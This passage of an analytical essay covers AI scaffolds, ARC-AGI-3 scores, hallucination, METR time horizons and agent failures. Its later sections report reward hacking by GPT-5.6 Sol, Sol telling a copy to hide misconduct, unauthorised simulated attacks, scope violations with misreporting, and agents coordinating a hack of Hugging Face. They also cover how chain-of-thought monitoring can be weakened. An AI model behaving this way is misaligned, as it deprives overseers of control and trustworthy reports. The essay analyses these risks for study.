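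The next table applies the formula to this example with invented values. It assumes a γ of 0.1, a natural logarithm and a score of 0.30 for the habit of subtracting.

| Examples (k) | ρ_d | d_r | γ log k | S for adding | The model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 | subtracts |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.43 | adds |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | subtracts |

The last row shows what Chang calls over-baiting, where support has almost stopped growing but the penalty for adding examples keeps rising until the model returns to its old habit. His measurements don't show this. GPT-4's accuracy on redefined operators was 0% without examples, 45% with one, 92% with two, 98% with four and 100% with eight. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy rose more gradually to 88% and had not declined by eight examples either.

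A decline might appear with longer prompts, but unless someone fixes γ in advance, the formula can fit an early decline, a late one or none within the tested range. Chang admits that the theory is a descriptive framework and "not a predictive calculus". The score is therefore more useful for describing prompts than for designing them, and the case for the four levels depends on the experiments.

### False hints and causal stories

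Chang's main experiment concerns sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. It uses 100 maths problems with false hints. A judge that doesn't know the solution compares the model's reasoning with its answer. If they conflict, the system discards the attempt, revises the prompt and tries again.

| System | Adopts false hints | Accepts valid hints |
|---|---|---|
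| GPT-3.5 | 0.0% | not reported |
| GPT-4o | 4.2% | not reported |
| GPT-5.1 | 11.4% | not reported |
| GPT-5.1 with MACI | 0.0% | 88% |

Chang infers that stronger models are more sycophantic because they can construct better justifications for a wrong hint, and that coordination removes the sycophancy without retraining. The fall from about 11 cases in 100 to none is unlikely to be chance, but a true rate of 3% could also produce no cases in 100.

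It is harder to judge whether the layer also made the model reject more valid hints. MACI rejected 12% of them, but there is no matching figure for GPT-5.1 alone. Chang himself describes a "Paranoia Tax", in which a model under strict checking abandons correct answers, as in the false alarm problem from the calculation above.

The figure of 11.4% can't be a share of 100 single trials, so it must come from repeated runs or a different denominator. Chang then uses the same number for the share of sycophantic failures in which the model's reasoning had found the right answer and recognised that the hint was wrong. If this is correct, the reasoning was right in only about one sycophantic failure in nine. A judge that looks for conflicts between reasoning and answer can't detect a failure when both are wrong in the same way, so it is unclear how it removed the rest.

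His other evidence comes from CausalT5k, a benchmark of causal questions that he helped create. It follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal reasoning. For a drug, the observational question is whether patients who take it recover more often. The interventional question is whether giving it to more patients would lead to more recoveries. The counterfactual question is whether a particular patient who took it and recovered would have recovered without it.

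Chang says he used 454 vignettes, but his counts for the three levels (100, 304 and 100) add up to 504. All the leading models he tested scored at least 96% on the benchmark's safety measure for observation. For counterfactuals, GPT-4-Turbo scored 75% and the much newer GPT-5.2 only 20%, a drop he attributes to excessive hedging. Making models set out the causal structure before answering improved the results, but he doesn't say by how much.

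Chang took part in all the main work behind these claims, including the anchoring theory, the audit of reasoning, the memory system and the benchmark. Several of the companion papers passed peer review, which is some reassurance. He also cites studies by other groups which found that debate between models, repeated sampling and feedback on individual steps make answers more reliable. Those studies support the general idea of adding checks, but they don't test his four levels or his formula.

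### A prediction that could fail

Unlike most critics of scaling, Chang says what would prove him wrong. He predicts that scaling or RL alone, without an external coordination layer, will not bring any model's counterfactual safety score within 10 points of its observational score on CausalT5k or a comparable benchmark. He expects that adding such a layer to an unchanged model would close most of the gap. The first prediction has no deadline, but a single counterexample would refute it. Chang couldn't dismiss a counterexample by calling a reasoning model's self-checking a form of coordination, because he counts RL as part of the language model.

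His newest data point is GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and the claim that the gap widens with capability is based on two models. GPT-6 Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 shows that a much stronger model can work out the effects of its actions, even with very little software around it. That makes it less plausible that scaling and RL don't improve causal reasoning. But the result doesn't refute him, because the games don't test reasoning about what would have happened if a past action had been different, and no user pushes the model towards a wrong answer.

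A simple, direct test would be to run current models on the two sets of vignettes. With 100 vignettes in each set, however, a gap of 10 points would be uncertain by about seven points either way, so researchers would need a larger sample to tell a narrow pass from a narrow fail.

### A team of specialists

Chang wants more control over one broad store of patterns. *Position*, from the same conference, instead predicts that the gains will come from dividing work among agents with different strengths. It begins with a problem it calls the Average Trap. Suppose two tasks share one weight, and the best value is 0 for the first and 2 for the second. If both tasks count equally, training settles on 1, which is best for neither. Two specialists could each use the best value for their own task.

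The mathematical argument compares one model that learns everything with K specialists and a router that sends each task to the right one. Leaving out constants, the errors after N training examples are:

error of one model ≈ N^(−1/D)

error of the specialists ≈ K × N^(−1/d)

D is the number of quantities needed to describe inputs of every kind, and d is the number needed for the most complicated single task. If d is much smaller than D, the specialists' error falls much faster. The table below assumes 10 specialists, D = 20 and d = 4.

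| Training examples | Error of one model | Error of the specialists |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 10⁶ | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 10⁹ | 0.35 | 0.06 |

*Position* calls this kind of advantage exponential, but most of it comes from the assumptions. The specialists start with the correct division into tasks and a router that makes almost no mistakes, while the single model has to learn in the full 20-dimensional space, with no way to discover that the data fall into simpler groups. Large networks clearly find some structure of this kind, or they couldn't learn language from a realistic amount of text.

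The derivation also assumes a network big enough to fit all its training data. Such a network could learn to behave differently on different tasks, which would remove much of the conflict behind the Average Trap. Dividing the examples among specialists also prevents each one from benefiting from what the others learned, whereas a single language model can apply grammar it learned from novels to legal documents.

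Division of labour can also happen inside a single network. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small router sends each token through only some parts of the network, and *Position* discusses the connection with this design. The argument therefore supports specialisation in general more than it supports teams of separate agents. Chang is sceptical of unregulated teams, writing that adding agents without a coordination layer "increases entropy, not intelligence".

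### What memory adds on ARC-AGI-3

The best measurements of what a scaffold contributes come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of games, because researchers have run the same models on it with different software around them. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of legal actions. The player has to work out what the objects are, how they behave and what counts as winning.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people playing the game for the first time. A score of 100% means completing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. People can solve all the games, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public set, presumably because most people fail some levels or take more actions than the baseline.

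In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with the official harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this low score to memory. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again from past moves and short notes. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. That limit holds about 42 grids at one character per cell, so in a long game the model lost the record of its early experiments.

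OpenAI kept Sol's private reasoning from one action to the next and replaced deletion with compaction, in which the software summarises a conversation that has become too long and continues from the summary. With these changes, Sol's score rose to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as many output tokens. It also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness.

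This is a simple form of external memory, and the result supports Chang's view that some apparent weaknesses of a language model come from the system around it. The result does not show continual learning, because the saved reasoning and summaries help the model only within one game.

### Letting the game check the model

Schema, a newer system than AlphaEvolve, also pairs a language model with an automatic check, but uses it to play unfamiliar games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe how it makes a language model behave somewhat like a physicist:

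1. The model decides which cells form objects and which of their properties matter.
2. It writes the rules of the game as a program that predicts what each action will do.
3. The system runs the program against the recorded history of the game. A wrong prediction tells the model that its rules need correcting.
4. The model uses the program to plan, acts in the real game and revises the rules if something unexpected happens.

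Suppose the program predicts that pressing "right" moves a blue square three cells. The square doesn't move when it is next to a wall, so the language model has to add a rule about walls. It can then try many routes inside the program without using up actions in the real game. The program is a world model of the kind LeCun considers necessary for planning, though a language model wrote it in code.

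With GPT-5.6 Sol, the three scaffolds gave these results on the public games:

| Scaffold | What the model keeps or checks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Official harness | Recent moves and short notes | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's settings | Its private reasoning and a summary of earlier play | 38.3% |
| Zeng and colleagues' Schema | A program of the rules, tested against the record | 95.35% |

The comparison suggests that a lack of memory explains part of the original failure, and that testing explicit rules improves performance far more than adding memory does. Schema reached 98.98% with two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5.

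These scores somewhat overstate Schema's ability. Zeng and colleagues ran the tests themselves on public games, and ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, has not verified the results. When Schema scored below 80 on a game, the team ran it again with a stronger model or more reasoning and kept the higher score. None of this is likely to account for a rise from 13% to 95%, but Schema would probably score lower on secret games with one attempt at each.

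Checking rules against the record also can't show which one is right when several fit. Chang gave models the examples 33 − 27 = 60 and 11 − 9 = 20, then asked for 15 − 8. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus added the numbers and answered 23. GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro subtracted them, multiplied by ten and answered 70. Both rules fit the examples. A game-playing agent can test such rules by choosing an action for which they predict different results, but a system that has only old records can't.

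### One model, two scores

GPT-6 Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from the secret games that ARC Prize uses for official results. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between actions and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for every level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts:

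| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The weights are the same in both columns, so the scaffold accounts for the difference. With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly matters, and even with none, Astra does far better than it does with maximum reasoning on the Standard harness. If "none" means no hidden reasoning to preserve, most of the gain in that row must come from how the adapter handles the history of the game. Good memory also lowered the cost, to about $19,000 for the 99.9% run, compared with $26,000 for the best run on the Standard harness.

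The model mattered as well as the scaffold. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the secret games with the Standard harness, and switching to Astra on the same harness added 55 points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is the fair comparison, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage had set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%. In July, Sol reached only 38.3% even with OpenAI's memory settings, though that was on the public games.

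Astra also does on its own some of what Schema makes other models do. In its notes on the Standard harness, it developed a compact shorthand for objects, rules and planned moves. When ARC Prize ran it in PRO-LONG, another harness that lets a model write and run code, it built its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat, model the moving patrols and compare its predictions with what happened.

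This result counts against Chang's argument that further training doesn't supply the coordination layer. A newly trained model tracked the state of a game, made plans and tested its own rules, although no one had built a separate module for each job. Chang could fairly reply that the model still needed software to store its notes or run its code, and that its score rose sharply when OpenAI's adapter managed its memory. The evidence suggests that newer models need less of the software that developers built around earlier ones.

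A good harness can also bring a weaker model up to a similar score. TNW reports that an Nvidia harness took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. Several combinations of model and harness can therefore score above 90% on ARC-AGI-3, and those scores are of little use for predicting which combination would do best on other tasks.

How far these gains carry over to other work depends largely on the quality of the checks. OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" the benchmark, but ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, so the agent can detect a wrong prediction at once without ever rejecting a correct one. This check is much more reliable than the 90% checker at the start of this section. An agent negotiating a contract has no such check and must rely on something more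 like Chang's judge, which read the reasoning without knowing the answer. The system that used this judge rejected about one good hint in eight.

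## How systems fail when parts are missing or badly joined

Software around a model can raise its scores enormously, as the ARC-AGI-3 results show, but every added part can also cause new failures. Some failures need no added parts. When asked for a stranger's birthday, a language model may invent one because it lacks both the fact and the ability to say that it doesn't have it. A new component may fix this kind of failure but cause another kind, which appears only after developers connect a capable model to something else, such as an automatic scorer it can deceive or a computer it has no permission to use.

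### Why models give confident false answers

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood produced by a language model. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Pre-training is part of the explanation. A network can learn to spell because spelling follows patterns, but nothing about a person's name predicts their birthday. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, prove that a model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate on the easier job of telling valid statements from false ones. For facts without a pattern, they expect a pre-trained model's error rate to be at least the share of those facts that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should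 get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors.

A model could avoid all these errors by saying "I don't know", and later training could teach it to do so. But most tests reward guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and the tenth gave only partial credit.

Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. One answers "I don't know" to the other 40 questions. The second guesses, and on average gets ten more right and gives 30 false answers.

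| Points for a wrong answer | Cautious model | Guesser |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 70 |
| −1 | 60 | 40 |
| −3 | 60 | −20 |

With the usual scoring in the top row, the model that invents 30 answers ranks higher. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. If the model has a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

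p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so the model gains by answering only when it is confident enough. A threshold of 75% gives the penalty of 3 in the last row. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) Kalai and colleagues want to change how the main benchmarks are scored, because adding a few hallucination tests would leave most of the incentive to guess in place.

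The incentive to guess is even stronger if developers use the same scoring for reinforcement learning. In the simple method described earlier, an admission of ignorance and a false answer both score 0, so training makes them less probable by the same amount, while making a lucky guess more probable.

On this account, a missing ability only partly explains hallucination. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier research which found that a model's internal activity contains signals about whether its answer is correct, and better scoring might teach the model to use them. That would fit the sufficiency view, since it requires no new component. Better scoring would not supply the missing fact, however. Web search often can, but a model that finds nothing still gains by guessing under the usual scoring.

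Newer models make fewer errors that come from weak reasoning. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, while the reasoning model R1 reliably counts letters by spelling the word out. Errors about facts that follow no pattern are harder to fix through better reasoning. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for avoiding invented facts in the AGI test of Hendrycks and colleagues.

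### What a time horizon measures

False answers would do less harm if users knew in advance which jobs a model could do reliably. The most quoted measure of this is METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses the average time of those who succeed as the length of each task. It then has an AI agent attempt every task several times, and fits a curve that can be written like this:

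P(success) = 1 / (1 + (L/h)^b)

L is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon therefore describes the difficulty of tasks the agent can manage, not how long it works. The agent usually takes several times less time than a person would need.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original set of tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. Those two values imply that b is about 0.58, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a third. This is a gentle slope, and on a gentle slope the user has to move to much shorter tasks to gain a little reliability:

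| Required success rate | Longest task for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 95% | about 2 minutes |
| 99% | about 7 seconds |

The last two rows extend the curve far beyond what METR would defend. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon accurately would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. If faults made 1% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect model would only just reach 99%.

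If every minute of work carried the same risk of a fatal error, as in the formula (1 − e)ⁿ from the previous section, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, or 93 minutes. The measured 80% horizon is much shorter, presumably because tasks that take people the same amount of time vary greatly in difficulty for a model. METR's results for GPT-5 fit this explanation. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

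METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists values for that set, which it says come from METR's data file:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |

The 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 nearly doubled without any change to the model, so a single value is not very reliable. The uncertainty ranges are also wide, and the one for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 27 to 170 minutes.

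### Marcus's objection to the 50% standard

In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and some commentators wrote that the model had broken the chart. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that this was true only at the arbitrary 50% success level, and that METR's existing tasks would leave plenty of room for improvement if it required 80% or 95%. Marcus has long regarded reliability as the main problem with generative AI, and he writes that a chart based on only 50% success "does not address reliable performance".

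He also points out that the tasks cover only software, and that engineers may oversee projects lasting months or years. He thinks much of the recent progress came from tools such as code interpreters and automatic verification. If so, that progress does not show that language models can keep improving through scale alone.

METR answers the main objection by pointing out that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown along very similar trends, so it expects the same at higher levels of reliability. This is reasonable over many years of models. But in the table above, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.4 between the two Claude models, while the 80% horizon grew by a factor of only 1.4, so a short-term jump in one may not appear in the other.

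A 50% success rate is worth less if the user can't tell which results are failures. A user with a dependable check can retry after a failure, and five independent attempts at a 50% task would produce at least one success 97% of the time. But GPT-5 failed every attempt at a third of the tasks near its horizon, so retrying would help it less. If it had an even chance on each attempt at the tasks with mixed results, five attempts would raise its success rate from 50% to only about 66%, and further attempts would add almost nothing.

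### Real work and questions of judgment

The horizon has since grown well beyond 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports results that METR published in November 2026, based on evaluations of public models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

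Agents' success rates look more modest inside an AI company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's research tasks without help. The bottom two rows of the table below are rough calculations from those figures, using METR's type of curve and the midpoint of each range of task lengths.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
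| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2¼ hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The calculation is uncertain because it fits a curve to only two points, and the 80% values lie far outside the range that OpenAI reported. Still, it shows how agents can become much more useful without becoming much more reliable. Success on long tasks rose so much that the curve flattened, and the 80% horizon hardly moved. The writer Ramez Naam similarly finds, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

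A horizon of two hours at work is compatible with one of a working week on a benchmark because the tasks differ. METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions and can be scored by software, and its timings come from people new to the project. OpenAI's tasks depend on an existing codebase and on knowledge that colleagues share. METR itself found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their success drops substantially when someone judges the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

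Skill is also uneven within a single job. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of launching tasks, and 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Judgment may be the weakest area. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

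Newer models are therefore reducing this failure quickly where software can check the work, and much more slowly where it can't. Supporters of the component view can count judgment as a missing part, while on the sufficiency view, developers have not yet found a good way to score it.

### Cheating on the score

Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting the measure instead of doing the intended task. A model that only writes text has few ways to do this, but an agent that can run commands may be able to access the tests, the stored answers or the program that records the score.

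Training reinforces attempts based only on their scores. Suppose that two of 16 attempts at a programming task solve it honestly, two pass by exploiting a fault in the tests, and twelve fail. Training then reinforces the cheats as strongly as the honest solutions. If the same trick works on many tasks while each honest solution works on only one, training reinforces the trick far more than any single honest solution.

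In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic harness. In some tasks, Sol obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
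|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

If a model cheats on a task, counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability, because it might have solved the task honestly if it had tried. But a success would credit the model with work it didn't do. Excluding these attempts removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which were already scarce. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so how evaluators treat a few attempts can change the estimate greatly.

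METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. From other benchmark results and the long-term trend, it concluded that Sol was not far ahead of its competitors. (OpenAI had a legal right to review the post before publication. METR says that the review did not change its conclusions.)

METR also believes that the prompts in the scaffold and the exact wording of a task affect how often a model cheats. A developer can therefore change the cheating rate without changing the model's weights. Sol's record shows that a newer model does not automatically cheat less. Greater skill helps a model find faults in the scoring as well as solve tasks honestly.

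### Agents that exceed their permission

A user who asks an agent to finish a job usually expects it to respect limits on, for example, which files it may change and which outside services it may use. Ordinary scoring can discourage an agent from stopping to ask for permission, much as it can discourage a chatbot from saying "I don't know."

Imagine a training task in which an agent can't continue without doing something it has no permission to do. If it stops and nobody is there to answer, it scores 0. If it goes ahead, it has a 60% chance of finishing and scoring 1. The developer deducts a penalty c whenever a monitor detects the violation, which happens with probability q. The expected score for going ahead is

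0.6 − qc

If the monitor detects one violation in ten, the penalty must exceed 6 for stopping to be the better choice. But if the penalty is very large, the agent may give up at every obstacle, including those it was allowed to overcome.

This is an invented example, but OpenAI has described a similar trade-off. It had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but shelved the release in late September because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope or report accurately what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The same model had become less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a difficult task is finished. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that it remains difficult to keep an agent within its limits while still letting it push through obstacles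 (Digital Trends, *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*). OpenAI had not yet established what caused the decline.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a severe form of the problem in simulated cybersecurity work. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports how often three OpenAI models completed an attack that nobody had authorised:

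| Model | Share of runs with an unauthorised simulated attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% (smaller set of tests) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

No real system was harmed. AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the models may have behaved differently because they recognised that they were in a simulation. The rates therefore don't predict how often the released product would do this. They suggest that the newer models were more willing to overstep, more able to succeed when they did, or both. The table can't separate the two because a completed attack requires both skill and willingness.

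Over several days in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the incident. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents communicated without authorisation and worked for days on getting the evaluation to accept cheating. An agent can thus hack its reward and exceed its permissions in the same act, when the most promising way to a higher score leads outside the task.

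### Reasoning that people can no longer use for oversight

Investigators often learn what an agent was trying to do by reading its chain of thought. In AISI's tests, for example, GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was outside the permitted scope and then took it anyway. A monitor that reads that reasoning in time could stop the action.

Training can make a model's written reasoning less useful as evidence of cheating. Suppose a model cheats in four attempts at a task and mentions the cheating in its reasoning in two of them. If the developer scores those two attempts 0 and leaves the others at 1, training makes silent cheating more likely. The monitor then reports fewer problems, although the model may cheat as often as before. METR therefore credits OpenAI for refraining from training against Sol's chain of thought.

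It even found some reassurance in Sol's obvious misbehaviour, because a company that detects crude cheating would probably detect something worse. By the same logic, a later model with far fewer visible faults could be worrying. The incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by Sol to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misconduct.

A model can also become less dependent on written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measured the length of task that GPT-6 Astra can complete half the time without a chain of thought. The result was probably 15 to 40 minutes of human work, and AISI had estimated 30 minutes for mathematics alone. The paper's researchers had earlier predicted about 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade, so the ability arrived years ahead of their forecast. The new estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly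 all the tasks they had.

Jobs that take a person several days are still far beyond that horizon, so an agent doing them has to write a lot down. But the decision to cheat or to use a forbidden service may need only a few minutes of thought, which a monitor would not see. The text can also become harder to read, as with the compact shorthand Astra developed in its notes on ARC-AGI-3. Newer models are clearly making this failure worse, and people who want better performance have little reason to reverse the trend.

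### Why a test of the model is not a test of the system

If the scaffold affects both what a model can do and how often it cheats, a safety result from one scaffold may not hold with another. A dangerous skill could depend on the scaffold as much as Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score did, and an evaluator who used the weaker scaffold would miss it.

The risk also depends on the number of copies. Suppose an agent does something harmful in one run out of 1,000. An evaluator who observes 100 runs has a 90% chance of seeing no harm. But if 1,200 independent agents each run once, there is a 70% chance that at least one of them does it. If the agents can exchange messages, a method that one agent discovers becomes available to all the others, and the calculation for independent agents greatly underestimates the risk.

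Testing the complete system is harder than testing a model, because users keep adding tools and connecting agents to each other. A developer can at least repeat the tests whenever it gives agents new access or a new way to communicate. The Decoder reported that, after the Hugging Face incident, METR called for independent investigators to examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned remedies would address its causes. Testing the finished model alone can't answer either question.

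A system can also be dangerous long before it is general. Two weeks before the Hugging Face incident began, METR had concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. That conclusion may well have been right, but breaking into a company's computers does not require the ability to fully automate research, good judgment about philosophy or a memory that lasts for months. The parts that LeCun, Hassabis and Chang consider missing would make a system more capable, but their absence does not guarantee safety. A threshold such as "AGI" is therefore too late a point to begin taking precautions.

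### The case that these are ordinary faults

All new technology has defects, and engineers may remove these as they have removed others. They can repair a fault in a scoring program, enforce a permission with software outside the model, and give "I don't know" a better score. None of this requires a new theory of intelligence. OpenAI evidently sees the defects in GPT-6.1 Astra this way. It kept the base model for later versions and planned to correct the deceptive behaviour with reinforcement learning that rewards staying in scope, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

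The best experimental support comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents propose training methods and data to improve scores on several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving a model's general ability. The agents worked on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and susceptibility to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules). Their best methods significantly reduced the targeted failures. The improvement carried over to a benchmark the agents had not used, to audits lasting several turns of conversation, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Giving the agents ideas from experienced human researchers at the start did not improve the results.

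If this approach works more widely, safety research could speed up along with everything else that AI agents do. But it depends on having a good measure, as "well-characterized" in the title suggests. Public benchmarks already existed for all ten failures, but not for 1,200 agents organising themselves during an evaluation, and nobody can train against a failure that has not yet been recognised. An agent that improves a model's safety score is under the same pressure as any other agent with a score, so the tests on unseen benchmarks and in audits matter more than the improvement on the original benchmarks.

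OpenAI is less confident than one would expect if these failures were ordinary faults. In a report on misalignment that Engadget quotes, it wrote that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". The rise in AISI's tests from 0% to 29.2% also happened while OpenAI was already working on these problems.

As a test, AISI could run new scenarios on each future model, with similar software around it, and track the rate of unauthorised actions alongside the model's skill. If the rate fell while skill kept rising, the faults would look much more ordinary. AISI would also have to check that the models had not merely become better at recognising tests.

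## Whether superintelligence can be specified and measured

AISI can track unauthorised attacks because it has defined what counts as one. Anyone who sets out to build superintelligence, as Sutskever's company has, also needs to define it, and researchers have proposed very different definitions.

### What the Moon landing had

An engineering project normally starts with a specification of what the finished thing must do. The engineers also need a way to measure how far they are from meeting it, a mechanism they have reason to think will work, and intermediate tests that reveal mistakes before the final attempt.

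In May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the United States to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely to Earth before the decade was out. Anyone would be able to tell whether this had happened. American experience of human spaceflight came to 15 minutes at that point, but engineers could calculate much of the remaining distance from the rocket equation, which physicists had known for decades:

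Δv = vₑ × ln(m₀/m₁)

Δv is the speed the rocket gains, vₑ is the speed of its exhaust, and m₀ and m₁ are the rocket's mass before and after it burns its propellant. Leaving Earth orbit for the Moon requires a Δv of about 3.1 kilometres per second. With an exhaust speed of 4.1 kilometres per second, m₀/m₁ has to be about 2.1, so roughly 53% of the mass in orbit must be propellant. NASA could also test the plan in parts. Astronauts docked two spacecraft in 1966, flew around the Moon in 1968, and took a lander to within about 15 kilometres of the Moon's surface in May 1969.

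NASA did start with gaps. It decided only in 1962 to use a separate lander that would rejoin the main ship in lunar orbit. But it was choosing among methods that physics clearly allowed, and superintelligence has larger gaps:

| | Moon landing | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A person lands on the Moon and returns alive by the end of the decade | Several rival definitions |
| Distance | The mass, speed and days of life support still missing | Benchmark scores, which can't rise above 100% |
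| Mechanism | Rockets | Disputed, including the role of language models |
| Intermediate tests | Docking, lunar orbit, trial descent | Many tests, in no agreed order |

The growth rate of effective computing power can be estimated, but it doesn't show how close superintelligence is, because nobody knows how much computing power superintelligence would need. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), puts the growth at about tenfold a year. It multiplies the yearly improvements in hardware (1.5 times), investment (2.5 times) and algorithms (3 times) to get 11.25, then rounds down.

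### Definitions in words

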